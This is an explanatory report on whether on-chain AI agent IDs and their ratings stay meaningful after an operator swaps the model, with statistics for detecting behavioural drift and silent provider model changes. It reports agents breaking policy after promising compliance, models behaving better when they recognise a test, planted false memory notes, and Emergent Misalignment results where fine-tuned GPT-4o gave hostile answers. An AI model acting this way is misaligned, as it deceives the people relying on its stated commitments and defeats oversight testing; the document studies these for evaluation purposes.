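| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with no proof of payment and no linked task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

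Most of these IDs don't lead to an agent that anyone could hire. On Ethereum, 53% of them had no registration file. Xiong and colleagues found that in 1% to 13% of registrations, depending on the blockchain, owners left the link blank and filled it in later, mostly within a day. These figures cover only the first time an owner sets the link, so they don't measure the rate of later changes. Nobody could calculate a full rate from the blockchain because it doesn't record when owners rewrite a file in place.

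There is better evidence about changes of ownership. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) followed the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum, all within about eight hours. In the first 100,000 blocks, or roughly two weeks, 1,816 of them were transferred at least once. Many of these transfers were probably not sales, so a transfer in the log is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that an agent was sold. Xiong and colleagues found platforms that register IDs in bulk and then hand them out, including one on Base that passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens to separate addresses.

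The feedback is weak evidence even before anyone changes a model. Almost none of it comes with proof that the reviewer had used the agent. Reviewers may have paid without attaching a receipt, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer typically used to pay agents there, and only 6.2% had. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service, but it is unlikely that most of them were customers.

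To look for Sybil attacks, in which one party runs many IDs that pose as independent, the researchers traced which account first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers who shared a source. A shared source suggests a Sybil attack but doesn't prove one, since a currency exchange can also be the first to fund the wallets of many unrelated people. However, the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, leaving the same scores with the same tags, which looks much more like software than like a crowd of exchange customers. The exact percentages depend on the method, but it seems fairly safe to conclude that a great deal of the feedback is automated.

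*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), which proposes a way to limit payments to untrusted agents, gives the same range of 59.2% to 90.6% for coordinated reviewers. It credits that range, and its figures on missing evidence and the cost of manipulation, to Xiong and colleagues, so the two papers don't provide independent measurements. Liu's dataset is separate and also shows heavy concentration, with one address responsible for 645 of 980 feedback records. But its agents are among those that Xiong and colleagues counted, so it isn't fully independent either.

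An average is also easy to move. The deployed contract accepts almost any number as a rating, up to 38 zeros in either direction. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one further rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

brings the average to any target *t*. To drag the bookkeeping agent from 98 down to 50, a competitor needs a single rating of 201 × 50 − 200 × 98 = −9,550. If the contract only accepted ratings from 0 to 100, the same drop would take 192 ratings of zero. At the median fee on Base, $0.0027 per rating, they would cost about 52 cents.

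The specification warns against using everyone's ratings unfiltered, so `getSummary` requires a list of reviewers. A customer who lists only reviewers she trusts is safe from this attack, but she needs a way to know whom to trust. Xiong and colleagues point out that the services the designers expected to rate the reviewers don't exist yet. Filtering by tag doesn't help much either. Reviewers use the tag "review" on both a five-point and a hundred-point scale, and on Base, 730 of the "ratings" above 100 are revenue figures.

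The market is young and has very little money in it. On Base, the median agent whose payments the researchers could trace had received 70 cents. A marketplace that accepts ratings only from paying customers would avoid most of these problems, and the bookkeeping agent's 200 ratings may be genuine. Xiong and colleagues make six sensible recommendations for ERC-8004, including tying each rating to a payment or task, using a median instead of an average, and limiting the influence of reviewers with a common source of funds. None of them would require a rating to record which configuration did the work, so a registry that adopted all six could still show 200 genuine reviews of a model the operator no longer uses.

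### Binding an ID to a configuration

There are several ways to tie an ID to what is running behind it. They differ a lot in cost, and only some work with closed models, which the operator rents through a provider's programming interface (API) without ever having the weights.

The easiest evidence to provide is a signed version record. The operator publishes a dated statement of which model, instructions and tools the agent uses, and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check that the holder of the key made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the signature doesn't show that the statement is true. A signed record works for a closed model because it needs nothing from the model's provider. If the operator lies, the record is evidence against it, which matters if the operator is a company that a customer can sue, and much less if it is known only by a wallet address.

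The operator can make the record more precise with hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one character of the file gives a different string, and with a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to make a second file that gives the same string. ERC-8004 lets an agent's owner store hashes on the blockchain as extra entries about the agent. QuickNode also suggests that customers keep the hash of a registration file they trust and compare it with the hashes of later versions. But that comparison only detects changes to the agent's description. To identify the configuration, the operator has to hash the weights, code and instructions.

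A published hash identifies the files the operator says the agent uses, but it doesn't prove that those files are processing the customer's receipts. An auditor with access to the operator's computers could check whether they are. If the model is closed, the operator can't hash its weights, so the record can contain only the model's name, and the customer relies on the provider not to change what runs under that name.

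Hardware attestation can show a customer which software started on a machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer's processor. When software starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer can check the signature and compare the hash with the one for the version that earned the ratings. If they match, she knows that the same code started on genuine hardware, provided she trusts the manufacturer and nobody has broken the protection. She also needs to know that this machine did her job, because an operator could show her an attestation from one computer and send her receipts to another. To rule this out, the protected software can create its own key and sign each result with it.

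For a closed model, the operator can use a TEE to prove that its own code sends the receipts to a particular provider. The customer can't verify what happens on the provider's computers unless the provider offers attestation too. Checking attestations on a blockchain can also require a lot of computation. In the standard's public discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, a contributor from the company Sparsity reported that a check can easily exceed Ethereum's computation limit, and recommended doing the checks in batches off the blockchain.

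The most demanding option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing everything that went into it. In machine learning, this is called zkML. The model's owner publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash, and supplies a proof with each output that those weights produced it from the given input. The customer doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer or see the weights.

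In principle this is ideal for closed models, but only the provider has the weights needed to produce the proof. Singh rates zkML as the most expensive of the available methods and the one that gives the highest assurance, and another contributor to the discussion thread said it already worked for smaller models. An operator that rents one of the leading models can't realistically expect the provider to supply such proofs. The proof would also cover only the model's own calculation, so the customer would still need assurance about the instructions, the memory and the code that posts the entry to the ledger.

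That contributor also described zkTLS, a technique for proving that data came from a particular web service, but doubted that it was relevant to checking an agent's execution. It might help with a closed model by showing that a reply came from the provider's servers and carried a certain model name, which would catch an operator who advertises an expensive model and uses a cheap one. The customer would still have to trust the provider about what the name refers to.

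### How much the hash should cover

Whichever method the operator uses, someone has to decide which parts of the configuration to include. Suppose the bookkeeping agent does one job a day for 200 days and adds to its memory after each job. In that time the operator changes the model once, edits the instructions five times and updates the code or tools 12 times, always on different days. The table shows how many different hashes this would produce, and the Beta score an average hash would earn if all its ratings were good.

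| The hash covers | Different hashes | Ratings per hash | Score if all are good | A change it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | 100 | 0.99 | The operator deletes the rule about asking before large entries |
| Model and instructions | 7 | About 29 | 0.97 | The operator connects a less reliable bank feed |
| Model, instructions, code and tools | 19 | About 11 | 0.92 | An attacker plants a false note in the memory |
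| Everything above and memory | 200 | 1 | 0.67 | A misleading receipt arrives with the current job |

If the hash includes memory, it changes with every job, so the agent can never build up a track record. Each hash has only one rating, and the score after 200 perfect jobs is the same as after one. If the hash leaves memory out, the agent can behave quite differently under the same hash. For example, a note in memory such as "this client's repairs are all improvements" could make a year of accounts wrong, and an attack like the one Hu and colleagues cite could plant it.

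The best compromise is probably to hash each part separately. The customer could then see that the memory has changed every day and the model once, and a marketplace could group ratings by model while still showing the other changes. The two-part identifier from Chan and colleagues is a simple version of this. The system half can cover the parts that change slowly, and the instance half can cover one client's history. They also suggest that an identifier might someday refer to an instance during a particular period. This would help an investigator find out what the agent had in memory when it made a bad entry, but it is far too specific for tracking reputation.

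An auditor can check an agent's memory separately if each new note includes a hash of the note before it. Nobody could then delete or rewrite an old note without breaking every later link, so the auditor could confirm that today's memory is last month's memory plus some additions. This is roughly what Zhao and Zhao require when an agent moves to a new system. The check wouldn't show whether the additions are any good, because an attacker's false note would still fit the chain. The auditor would also need to read the notes, and clients may not want a stranger to see their accounts.

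Separate hashes leave two problems. First, parts outside the operator's control can change without affecting any hash the operator publishes. The firm that runs the bank feed can rewrite its software and keep the same web address, just as a model provider can change a model and keep the same name. Second, a hash shows that something changed but not how much. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions gives a completely new hash, and so does deleting the rule about large entries. Someone has to read the edit or test the agent to tell these changes apart.

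### What an ID can support in late 2026

A service can use an ID to block the agent, and an investigator can use it to link incidents that happened in different places. If a registry has checked who the operator is, a customer can also use the ID to find out whom to complain to. An ERC-8004 number isn't enough for that by itself, because its owner is a wallet address and anyone can create one. When an operator replaces the model, an unchanged ID shows at most that whoever controlled the agent's key or password still does. It is evidence of how well the new model does bookkeeping only to the extent that the same operator tends to choose good models.

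An ID that is reliably linked to the agent's configuration can also help a customer decide whether earlier ratings still apply. If Tuesday's attestation matches Monday's, she has good reason to apply Monday's ratings, at least if the agent's memory and the type of work haven't changed much. If it doesn't match, she needs other evidence. For most agents that run on closed models, the best available link is still the operator's signed statement and the provider's name for the model.

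Standards work had not closed this gap by October 2026. More than 550,000 agents had blockchain IDs by then, according to Zhang and colleagues, but ERC-8004 was still a draft in September. Its designers had planned a third contract, the Validation Registry, where independent checkers could record the results of attestations, proofs or repeated jobs. Singh reports that they withdrew it for rework with specialists in trusted hardware and left it out of the official deployment. Even in the second draft, a validation request covers a particular job under the agent's number, so a pass would be evidence about that job and wouldn't automatically apply to the agent's next version.

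Other proposals build on the ERC-8004 number. Under ERC-8126, an Ethereum proposal for verifying agents, the checker looks up the agent's ERC-8004 number and takes its details from the current registration file. That file need not identify the model, so checking it can miss a change of model. *Composition Note*, by Wu, Zwicker and Merlini, describes how to combine ERC-8004 identity with separate layers of proof about what an agent did. Concordium, another blockchain, has a version of the identity registry with a function for revoking an agent, which is useful when an agent needs to be shut down. Outside blockchains, Narvaneni and Ravi (2026) have submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, a draft on web-style addresses for agents. The draft is a work in progress, dated October 2026, and expires in April 2027.

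A marketplace that runs its own database can already require operators to file a signed version record with every update, and link each rating to the record in force when the agent did the job. An operator could still lie, and a provider could change a model without telling anyone. But the customer looking at the bookkeeping agent would see 200 ratings for the old model and none for the new one, which an ERC-8004 average wouldn't show.

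## Test whether the behaviour has changed

A customer who waited for ratings of the new model would need a long time to learn whether the agent's work had got worse. If the share of good jobs had fallen from 98% to 95%, she would need about 585 rated jobs from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing. The bookkeeping agent has only 200 ratings for the old model and none for the new one. At one job a day, it would take more than a year and a half to collect 585 for the new model, and the operator will probably have changed the model again by then.

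It is much quicker to give both versions of the agent the same large set of test jobs and compare the results. The operator can do this most easily because it has both configurations, but results from a marketplace or an auditor would be more believable.

### Comparing the two versions

The comparison has five steps:

1. Choose behaviours that matter for the work, and prepare test jobs with known right answers. For the bookkeeper, these could include old receipts that an accountant has already sorted, large entries where the agent should stop and ask, and messages in which a client presses it to backdate an invoice. Decide now how big a fall in performance would matter, before anyone has seen a result.
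2. Run the old configuration on all the test jobs, then run it again in a fresh session. The difference between the two runs shows the replication variance, which is how much results vary when nothing has changed.
3. Run the new configuration on the same jobs, with the same instructions, memory and tools.
4. Score what each version did, such as the entries it posted, and ignore what it promised to do.
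5. Compare the difference between versions with the replication variance and with the limit from step 1.

The results are hard to interpret without step 2, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, the calculation can change slightly depending on which other customers' requests the provider processes at the same time.

Suppose the test set has 1,060 receipts. The old version sorts 1,007 correctly on its first run and 1,002 on its second, a difference of 0.5 percentage points. The new version sorts 975 correctly, 3.0 points below the old version's first run. The 95% interval for that fall, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, is 0.9 to 5.1 points. The fall is behavioural drift, because the interval excludes zero and the fall is well above the replication variance.

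Behaviour can also change while the score stays the same. If both versions get 95% of receipts right but fail on entirely different ones, they disagree on 10%. A client whose receipts are mostly the kind the new version gets wrong will notice, so it is worth comparing the results receipt by receipt.

The operator has to do all this while the old model is still available. Once the provider retires it, nobody can run the old configuration, and the operator can compare the new version only with whatever results they saved.

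### What happened when researchers swapped three models

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of this procedure in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They held an agent's external state fixed, changed the model, and measured whether the agent still followed company policy under pressure.

The study used 12 scenarios from an existing benchmark, one from each of 12 regulated domains. Each scenario had eight versions, which combined four pressure conditions (none, urgency, a manager's insistence, and an argument that the rule doesn't apply) with two kinds of instructions, one of which explicitly told the agent to comply. This made 96 test items. The external state was a persona with four principles, such as treating rules as non-negotiable, and three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners.

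The researchers ran three open-weight models on 96 items, five times under each of four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs. The first condition used the external state, the second repeated this in a fresh session, the third removed the persona and memories, and the fourth added a note about the model change. In each run, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it the scenario, and then challenged its decision. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the answers.

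| | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemma4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed policy after pressure | 93.8% | 97.1% | 94.5% |
| Broke policy after promising to follow it | 6.2% | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| Difference between two runs of the same configuration, in points | −0.5 (−3.4 to 2.3) | −0.8 (−2.5 to 0.8) | +0.2 (−2.9 to 3.1) |
| Effect of the persona and memories, in points | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.3) | +5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) | +1.2 (−2.1 to 4.8) |
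| Effect of the note about the change, in points | +1.5 (−1.3 to 4.3) | −1.4 (−3.5 to 0.7) | −0.6 (−3.5 to 2.1) |

Swapping GLM and Gemma changed the compliance rate by 3.3 points (95% interval 0.7 to 6.2), and swapping Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5 points (0.1 to 5.3). The difference between GLM and DeepSeek was 0.7 points (−1.8 to 3.5). Kang and colleagues conclude that whether a swap changes the agent's behaviour depends on the pair of models.

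The agents' promises were useless for telling the models apart. In every run, the judge scored the agent's stated commitment to policy at 4 or 5 out of 5, and the models averaged between 4.90 and 4.98. Yet the agents then broke the policy in between 2.9% and 6.2% of runs. Kang and colleagues say that a more specific question might have produced more varied answers. But an operator who asks the new bookkeeper whether it will still check before posting large entries should expect it to say yes.

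The persona and memories helped only Gemma. Without them, Gemma followed policy in about 91% of runs, which is below GLM's rate with them. With them, Gemma had the highest rate of the three models. An operator therefore can't assume that instructions which made the old model follow policy will do the same for the new one. The note about the model change, which told the agent that its "identity, values, and accumulated experience remain unchanged", had no clear effect on any model.

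These results are good evidence that a swap can matter, but the exact numbers are less certain. Each model's 480 runs per condition were five repeats of 96 items built from 12 scenarios, so they contain much less information than 480 unrelated cases would. Kang and colleagues also didn't correct for comparing several pairs. A standard correction for three comparisons would widen the intervals by about a fifth, which would bring zero inside the Gemma–DeepSeek interval and leave GLM–Gemma on the borderline. The researchers also left out 13 to 20 of GLM's runs in each condition because the judge couldn't classify them. Those were about 3% to 4% of each condition's runs, which is about as large as the drift the researchers were trying to measure.

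### When the test finds no difference

Kang and colleagues treat the GLM–DeepSeek swap as preserving the agent's identity because its 0.7-point difference was within the replication variance. This conclusion is too strong, because the interval for the difference includes 3.5 points, slightly more than the drift they detected between GLM and Gemma. If DeepSeek really is 3.5 points better, moving from DeepSeek to GLM raises the agent's rate of policy violations from 5.5% to 9%.

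An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference unless the data rule that out. With few enough runs they almost never will, so an operator who wants to report "no significant change" can test the agent on only ten receipts.

Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption. The tester first chooses a margin δ, the largest difference she is willing to ignore. If *p*(old) and *p*(new) are the true success rates, the test assumes that

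|*p*(new) − *p*(old)| ≥ δ

and asks whether the data rule this out. In practice, she runs one test against a fall of δ or more and another against a rise of δ or more. If both reject at the 5% level, she concludes that the versions are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ.

For GLM and DeepSeek, the reported 95% interval implies a 90% interval of roughly −1.5 to 2.9. The models are therefore equivalent within 5 points but not within 2, and the estimated upper limit is too close to 3 to judge equivalence at that margin. A 5-point margin is wide for an agent that fails 5% of the time, since it allows the failure rate to double.

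A customer who would be happy with a better bookkeeper only needs to test whether the bookkeeper has got worse, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. The marketplace might also want to test whether it has got better, because an improvement makes the old ratings inaccurate too.

A comparison can show a difference, show that any difference is smaller than the margin, or be inconclusive because there were too few runs. With enough data, it can also show a difference that is real but too small to matter. The operator should not treat an inconclusive result as a pass, and should either run more tests or tell customers that it doesn't know whether the behaviour has changed. How much of the old track record should count after each result is a separate decision.

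### How many runs it takes

The standard formula for detecting a change from success rate *p*₁ to *p*₂ is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *n* is the number of independent runs per version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting both rises and falls, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a fall from 95% to 92%,

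*n* = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,060.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a small change takes a large sample. The table gives other cases, with the same 80% chance of success where it applies.

| Aim | Independent runs |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 95% to 90% | About 430 per version |
| Detect a fall from 95% to 92% | About 1,060 per version |
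| Detect a fall from 95% to 94% | About 8,150 per version |
| Show that two versions at 95% are within 3 points | About 900 per version |
| Show that two versions at 95% are within 2 points | About 2,030 per version |
| Show that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 of the new version, with no failures |

By this formula, 480 independent runs per model would detect a fall from 95% to 92% slightly less than half the time.

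The last row uses a different calculation. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is 0.999 to the power *n*. This drops below 5% at about 3,000 runs, so a tester who has seen 3,000 clean runs can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one run fails, she needs about 4,700 runs in total, with no second failure. Sorting 3,000 receipts is a modest test, but few operators will pay for 3,000 full year-end reconciliations. The old track record can't replace these runs, because 200 ratings contain almost no information about failures that happen once in 1,000 jobs.

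Repeating the same receipt gives less information than using a new one. If a tester runs each receipt *m* times and the results for one receipt have a correlation of ρ, the number of runs has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With five runs per receipt and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the test needs three times as many runs, so 1,060 independent runs become 3,180 runs on 636 receipts. Repeats still help if good test receipts are scarce. Otherwise, it is better to run 1,060 different receipts once each, which takes a third as many runs.

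The tester needs fewer receipts if she gives both versions the same ones, because some receipts are hard for both and she can compare the versions on each one. Suppose the old version is right and the new one wrong on 5% of receipts, and the reverse is true on 2%. Accuracy has still fallen by 3 points, but about 610 receipts are enough to detect it.

Reducing measurement noise also helps. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, first calculated that they would need 248 simulated histories to detect a five-point effect. The number was that high partly because their note-taking setup was keeping only 46% of the evidence it needed. After they fixed the setup, the scores were steadier and 48 histories were enough. They sensibly counted each history as one data point, even though it came with 160 questions.

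### Whether the new model can use the old memory

Kang and colleagues wrote one short memory and gave it to every model. But the old model wrote much of the bookkeeper's memory while working for clients. Goyal and Ray tested what happens when a new model inherits such notes. They used two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and questions whose answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training.

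In one format, the model summarised the history in free-form notes. In another, it filled in records with a fixed schema, a set list of fields such as project, deadline and value. The table shows how many questions each model then answered correctly.

| | Llama with its own memory | Llama with Qwen's | Qwen with its own memory | Qwen with Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | 37.6% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
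| Fixed-schema records | 84.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Qwen did 13.3 points worse with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama did 9.9 points better with Qwen's. The main reason seems to be that Llama left out more. In a preliminary check, its notes kept 64.5% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, compared with 85.6% for Qwen's. Goyal and Ray estimate that about 80% of the accuracy lost with notes was lost when the model wrote them. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style didn't help, because it can't restore missing facts.

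These comparisons hold the reading model fixed, which is the right way to measure whether memory is portable, but an operator who swaps models changes the reader too. When an agent moves from Llama to Qwen and keeps its notes, its accuracy falls from 37.6% to 33.9%, a drop of 3.7 points rather than the 13.3 found with a fixed reader. With fixed-schema records, the same move raises accuracy from 84.6% to 98.8%, and the reverse move lowers it by about 14 points. The records survive both swaps almost perfectly, so an operator who moves from Qwen to Llama may be right to report that the memory transferred without loss and still have a much less accurate agent.

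Averages can hide this. Across both directions, inheriting notes produced a slight average gain of 1.5 points, and an unplanned equivalence check put the average effect within 5 points of zero. That average is little help to anyone moving from Llama to Qwen. The operator should test the specific swap it plans to make, using the agent's actual memory.

Some agents search their memory by converting each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looking for similar lists. Goyal and Ray upgraded the program that makes the embeddings. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 54.5% when they converted every passage again, but only to 47.5% when they converted half. The half-converted system produced no error messages, so an operator could easily miss the problem.

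Keeping the original history makes repairs possible. Rewriting the old notes without the original history restored 90% of the new model's normal performance in none of the 48 histories. With it, Qwen reached that level in 34 of the 48, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never did, because it ran out of output space each time. This is a good reason for a bookkeeper to keep the original receipts and messages for as long as clients and privacy law allow.

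The models were small and the histories were artificial, and larger models may take better notes. The fixed schema also suited the test unusually well because the researchers built it from the same fields as the histories. Even so, step 3 needs to use the agent's real memory, or the test may miss a large part of the change.

### Tests that measure identity

Other researchers have tried to measure an agent's identity more directly. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, propose five metrics:

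| Metric | How to measure it | Example for the bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Start the agent many times and count how often it describes itself as expected | It gives its registered name and role |
| Continuity | Ask about things that came up earlier in the session and count the right answers | It recalls a client number from ten messages ago |
| Consistency | Ask the same question in different words and count the pairs of answers that agree | It picks the same account however the client phrases the request |
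| Persistence | Compare its description of itself and its goals from one session to the next | It still describes its job as reconciling accounts |
| Recovery | Mislead the agent, correct it, and measure how far it returns to its original state | It drops a false rule after the operator corrects it |

Continuity and consistency come closest to what a customer pays for. Recovery is also useful, and its formula is easy to apply:

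recovery = 1 − (distance from the original after correction) / (distance from the original before correction)

with a minimum of zero. If a misleading message moves the agent 0.40 away from its original answers and a correction brings it back to 0.10, the recovery score is 0.75.

The persistence score works less well for updates. It divides the change between consecutive sessions by the largest change between any two sessions in the test, and subtracts the result from 1. With only one session before the update and one after, both are the same change, so the score is close to 0 however small the change was. An operator would need several sessions before and after the update to get a meaningful score.

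In Perrier and Bennett's first five experiments, which used simulated agents, every reported score was 0 or 1, and identifiability was always 0. In later experiments with GPT-4o-mini, agents that failed to state their name and role could still plan well when they had suitable tools. In another experiment, agents had perfect persistence scores whether or not they had a system for retrieving memories, but they planned worse with it. The experiments were small, and Perrier and Bennett call their framework a first iteration. The results give little reason to think that an agent with a stable description of itself will also do stable work.

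A newer benchmark has a similar result for facts about an agent's identity. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, created 16 artificial identities, each with a name, a "parent" agent, a mission and a set of values. They installed each one in three model configurations and asked 32 questions each time, which gave 1,536 responses. The parent's name appeared in all 48 responses when they asked for it directly, but in only one when they asked the agent to describe who it was and where it came from. In a follow-up with eight identities, asking for specific details raised the number of self-descriptions with all three identifying names from zero to seven. The agents had the information but usually left it out unless they were asked for it.

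The benchmark also tests whether an agent acts on its values, which is more relevant to a customer. But Zhao and Zhao compared separately installed agents rather than one agent before and after a change of model, so their results don't show how much of an agent's identity survives an update.

They had two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, grade the same 768 responses. Claude's grades averaged 12.5 points lower on the main score, and the two models gave identical grades less than half the time. An operator who graded the old version with one judge and the new version with the other could therefore find a 12.5-point drift in an agent that hadn't changed, almost four times the largest drift Kang and colleagues measured. Using the same judge for both versions avoids this mistake, though a judge can still favour one model's style. For a bookkeeper, it is better to check the posted entries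 against an accountant's answers, which doesn't require a judge.

### Changes that nobody announces

An operator can't run the comparison at the right time if it doesn't know that the model has changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Those versions are now outdated, but a provider can still change what customers get under the same name.

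Running a benchmark every hour would catch many such changes, but it is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper test. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records these logarithms. They vary between identical requests, so the test averages several requests from each of two dates and compares the averages. To check whether the difference could be chance, it repeatedly shuffles the results from both dates together, splits them into two groups, and counts how often the difference between the groups is at least as large.

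In trials on open-weight models, this method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a small multiple-choice benchmark. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. The main drawback is that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

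A later method needs only the model's ordinary output. At the lowest randomness setting, a model usually starts every reply to a given prompt with the same token. For some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, so the first token varies between them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call these prompts border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one token appears every time.

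Chauvin and colleagues test five border inputs, which are prompts where the model's output switches between two tokens, three times each. One prompt isn't enough, because a model that switches evenly between two tokens will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. All five prompts would do this by chance only about once in 1,000 tests. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The provider's public log confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January, the provider started sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. A bookkeeping agent set up to use the first model would have started running on the second without its operator doing anything.

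A dishonest provider could also switch models on only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't spot the test and send it to the right model. The auditor needs full access to a trusted copy of the model, so the test can't be used on most closed models.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that requires only a trusted source of answers, such as the model developer's own service. The paper is about relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. An auditor asks the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Different models favour different options, so the pattern of choices can identify the model. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each, compares the answers with 1,000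 stored answers per question from the trusted source, and combines the five comparisons into one result.

Across 16 current models, the test detected most cases in which one model replaced another, including models from the same family. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs were analysed. A provider that recognised the questions could still evade the test by sending them to the right model. Different settings or hidden instructions could trigger an alarm even when the model was the same.

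That last point makes the test hard to use on a finished agent. The bookkeeper's instructions will affect which colour it picks, so the auditor would need a trusted copy of the whole agent for comparison. An operator can use these tests more easily on the model it rents. The tests show that something has changed but not whether bookkeeping has got worse, and a single step of extra training may make no difference to how the agent sorts receipts. An alarm, like a failed attestation, is best treated as a reason to run the five-step comparison.

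### What a behaviour profile can miss

A behaviour profile covers only what somebody thought to test, and a change can affect behaviour unrelated to its purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. The effect didn't appear when the training examples said the user wanted insecure code for a class, so narrow training doesn't always have such broad effects.

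An operator that trains the bookkeeper to follow one client's unusual account codes will naturally test how it handles those codes. The operator should also test a few behaviours it did not mean to change, such as whether the agent still asks before posting large entries and leaves other clients' files alone.

Rare failures are hard to rule out even for behaviours on the list. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be just under 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that posts 10,000 entries a day would post almost ten bad ones. Test jobs are also easier than work in which somebody is trying to deceive the agent, unless the tester includes such attempts. Some models can recognise a test and behave better during it, so good results may not carry over to real work.

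Finally, a behaviour profile fits a copy as well as the original. A competitor that used the same model, instructions and tools could match the old profile more closely than the updated bookkeeper does, even though it has never worked for any of the 200 customers who left ratings. If a matching profile were enough to claim a track record, anyone who could reproduce the agent could claim its 196 good jobs.

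## Work out what an operator could gain by keeping the old reputation

A track record is worth copying because customers use it to choose an agent. The operator of the bookkeeping agent doesn't need to copy one, because the agent's existing ratings will keep attracting customers after the operator replaces the model, whether or not the new model is any good.

### Four ways a kept reputation can mislead

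| What happens | Who gains | Does it need bad intent? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator quietly puts in a cheaper model | The operator, a little on every job | Some, since the operator must at least prefer not to find out whether the work got worse |
| The operator swaps the configuration just before a valuable job | The operator, a lot on one job | Yes |
| The operator sells the agent ID | The seller gets a price for the ratings, and the buyer gets the customers | No, but a sale suits a buyer who has it |
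| An honest update turns out worse | Nobody for long | No |

When an operator switches to a cheaper model, it can be hard to tell dishonesty from an honest mistake. One operator might test the new model thoroughly, find no difference and be wrong. Another might skip the test because the new model saves money, which is not quite honest but would be difficult to prove. Sometimes the operator doesn't know about the change, as when a provider started answering requests for one Mistral model with another.

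A customer sees the same listing in all four cases. The threat of bad ratings can discourage an operator who is considering cheating but still needs the name. It can't prevent an honest mistake, and it has little effect on a seller who already has the money.

### How long the ratings take to fall

Suppose the share of good jobs drops from 98% to 70% on the day of the swap. After *n* further jobs, the agent will on average have 196 + 0.7*n* good ratings out of 200 + *n*. Its lifetime average reaches 90% when

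(196 + 0.7*n*) / (200 + *n*) = 0.90

Suppose an agent has 200 ratings averaging 98%, and after a change only 70% of its jobs are good. Its average reaches 90% after *n* more jobs, where 196 + 0.7*n* = 180 + 0.9*n*, so *n* = 80. By then about 24 customers have received bad work. The delay grows in proportion to the length of the record, so an agent with 2,000 ratings at 98% could do 800 more jobs, about 240 of them bad, before its average reached 90%.

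An average over the last 50 jobs reacts much faster. After *k* new jobs, it covers 50 − *k* old jobs and *k* new ones, which gives

[0.98 × (50 − *k*) + 0.70 × *k*] / 50 = 0.98 − 0.0056*k*

This falls below 0.90 at the fifteenth job, when four or five have gone wrong, however long the older record is.

The drawback of a short window is that a few unlucky jobs can make a good agent look bad. The last two columns below show how likely this is at any given moment for agents whose quality hasn't changed.

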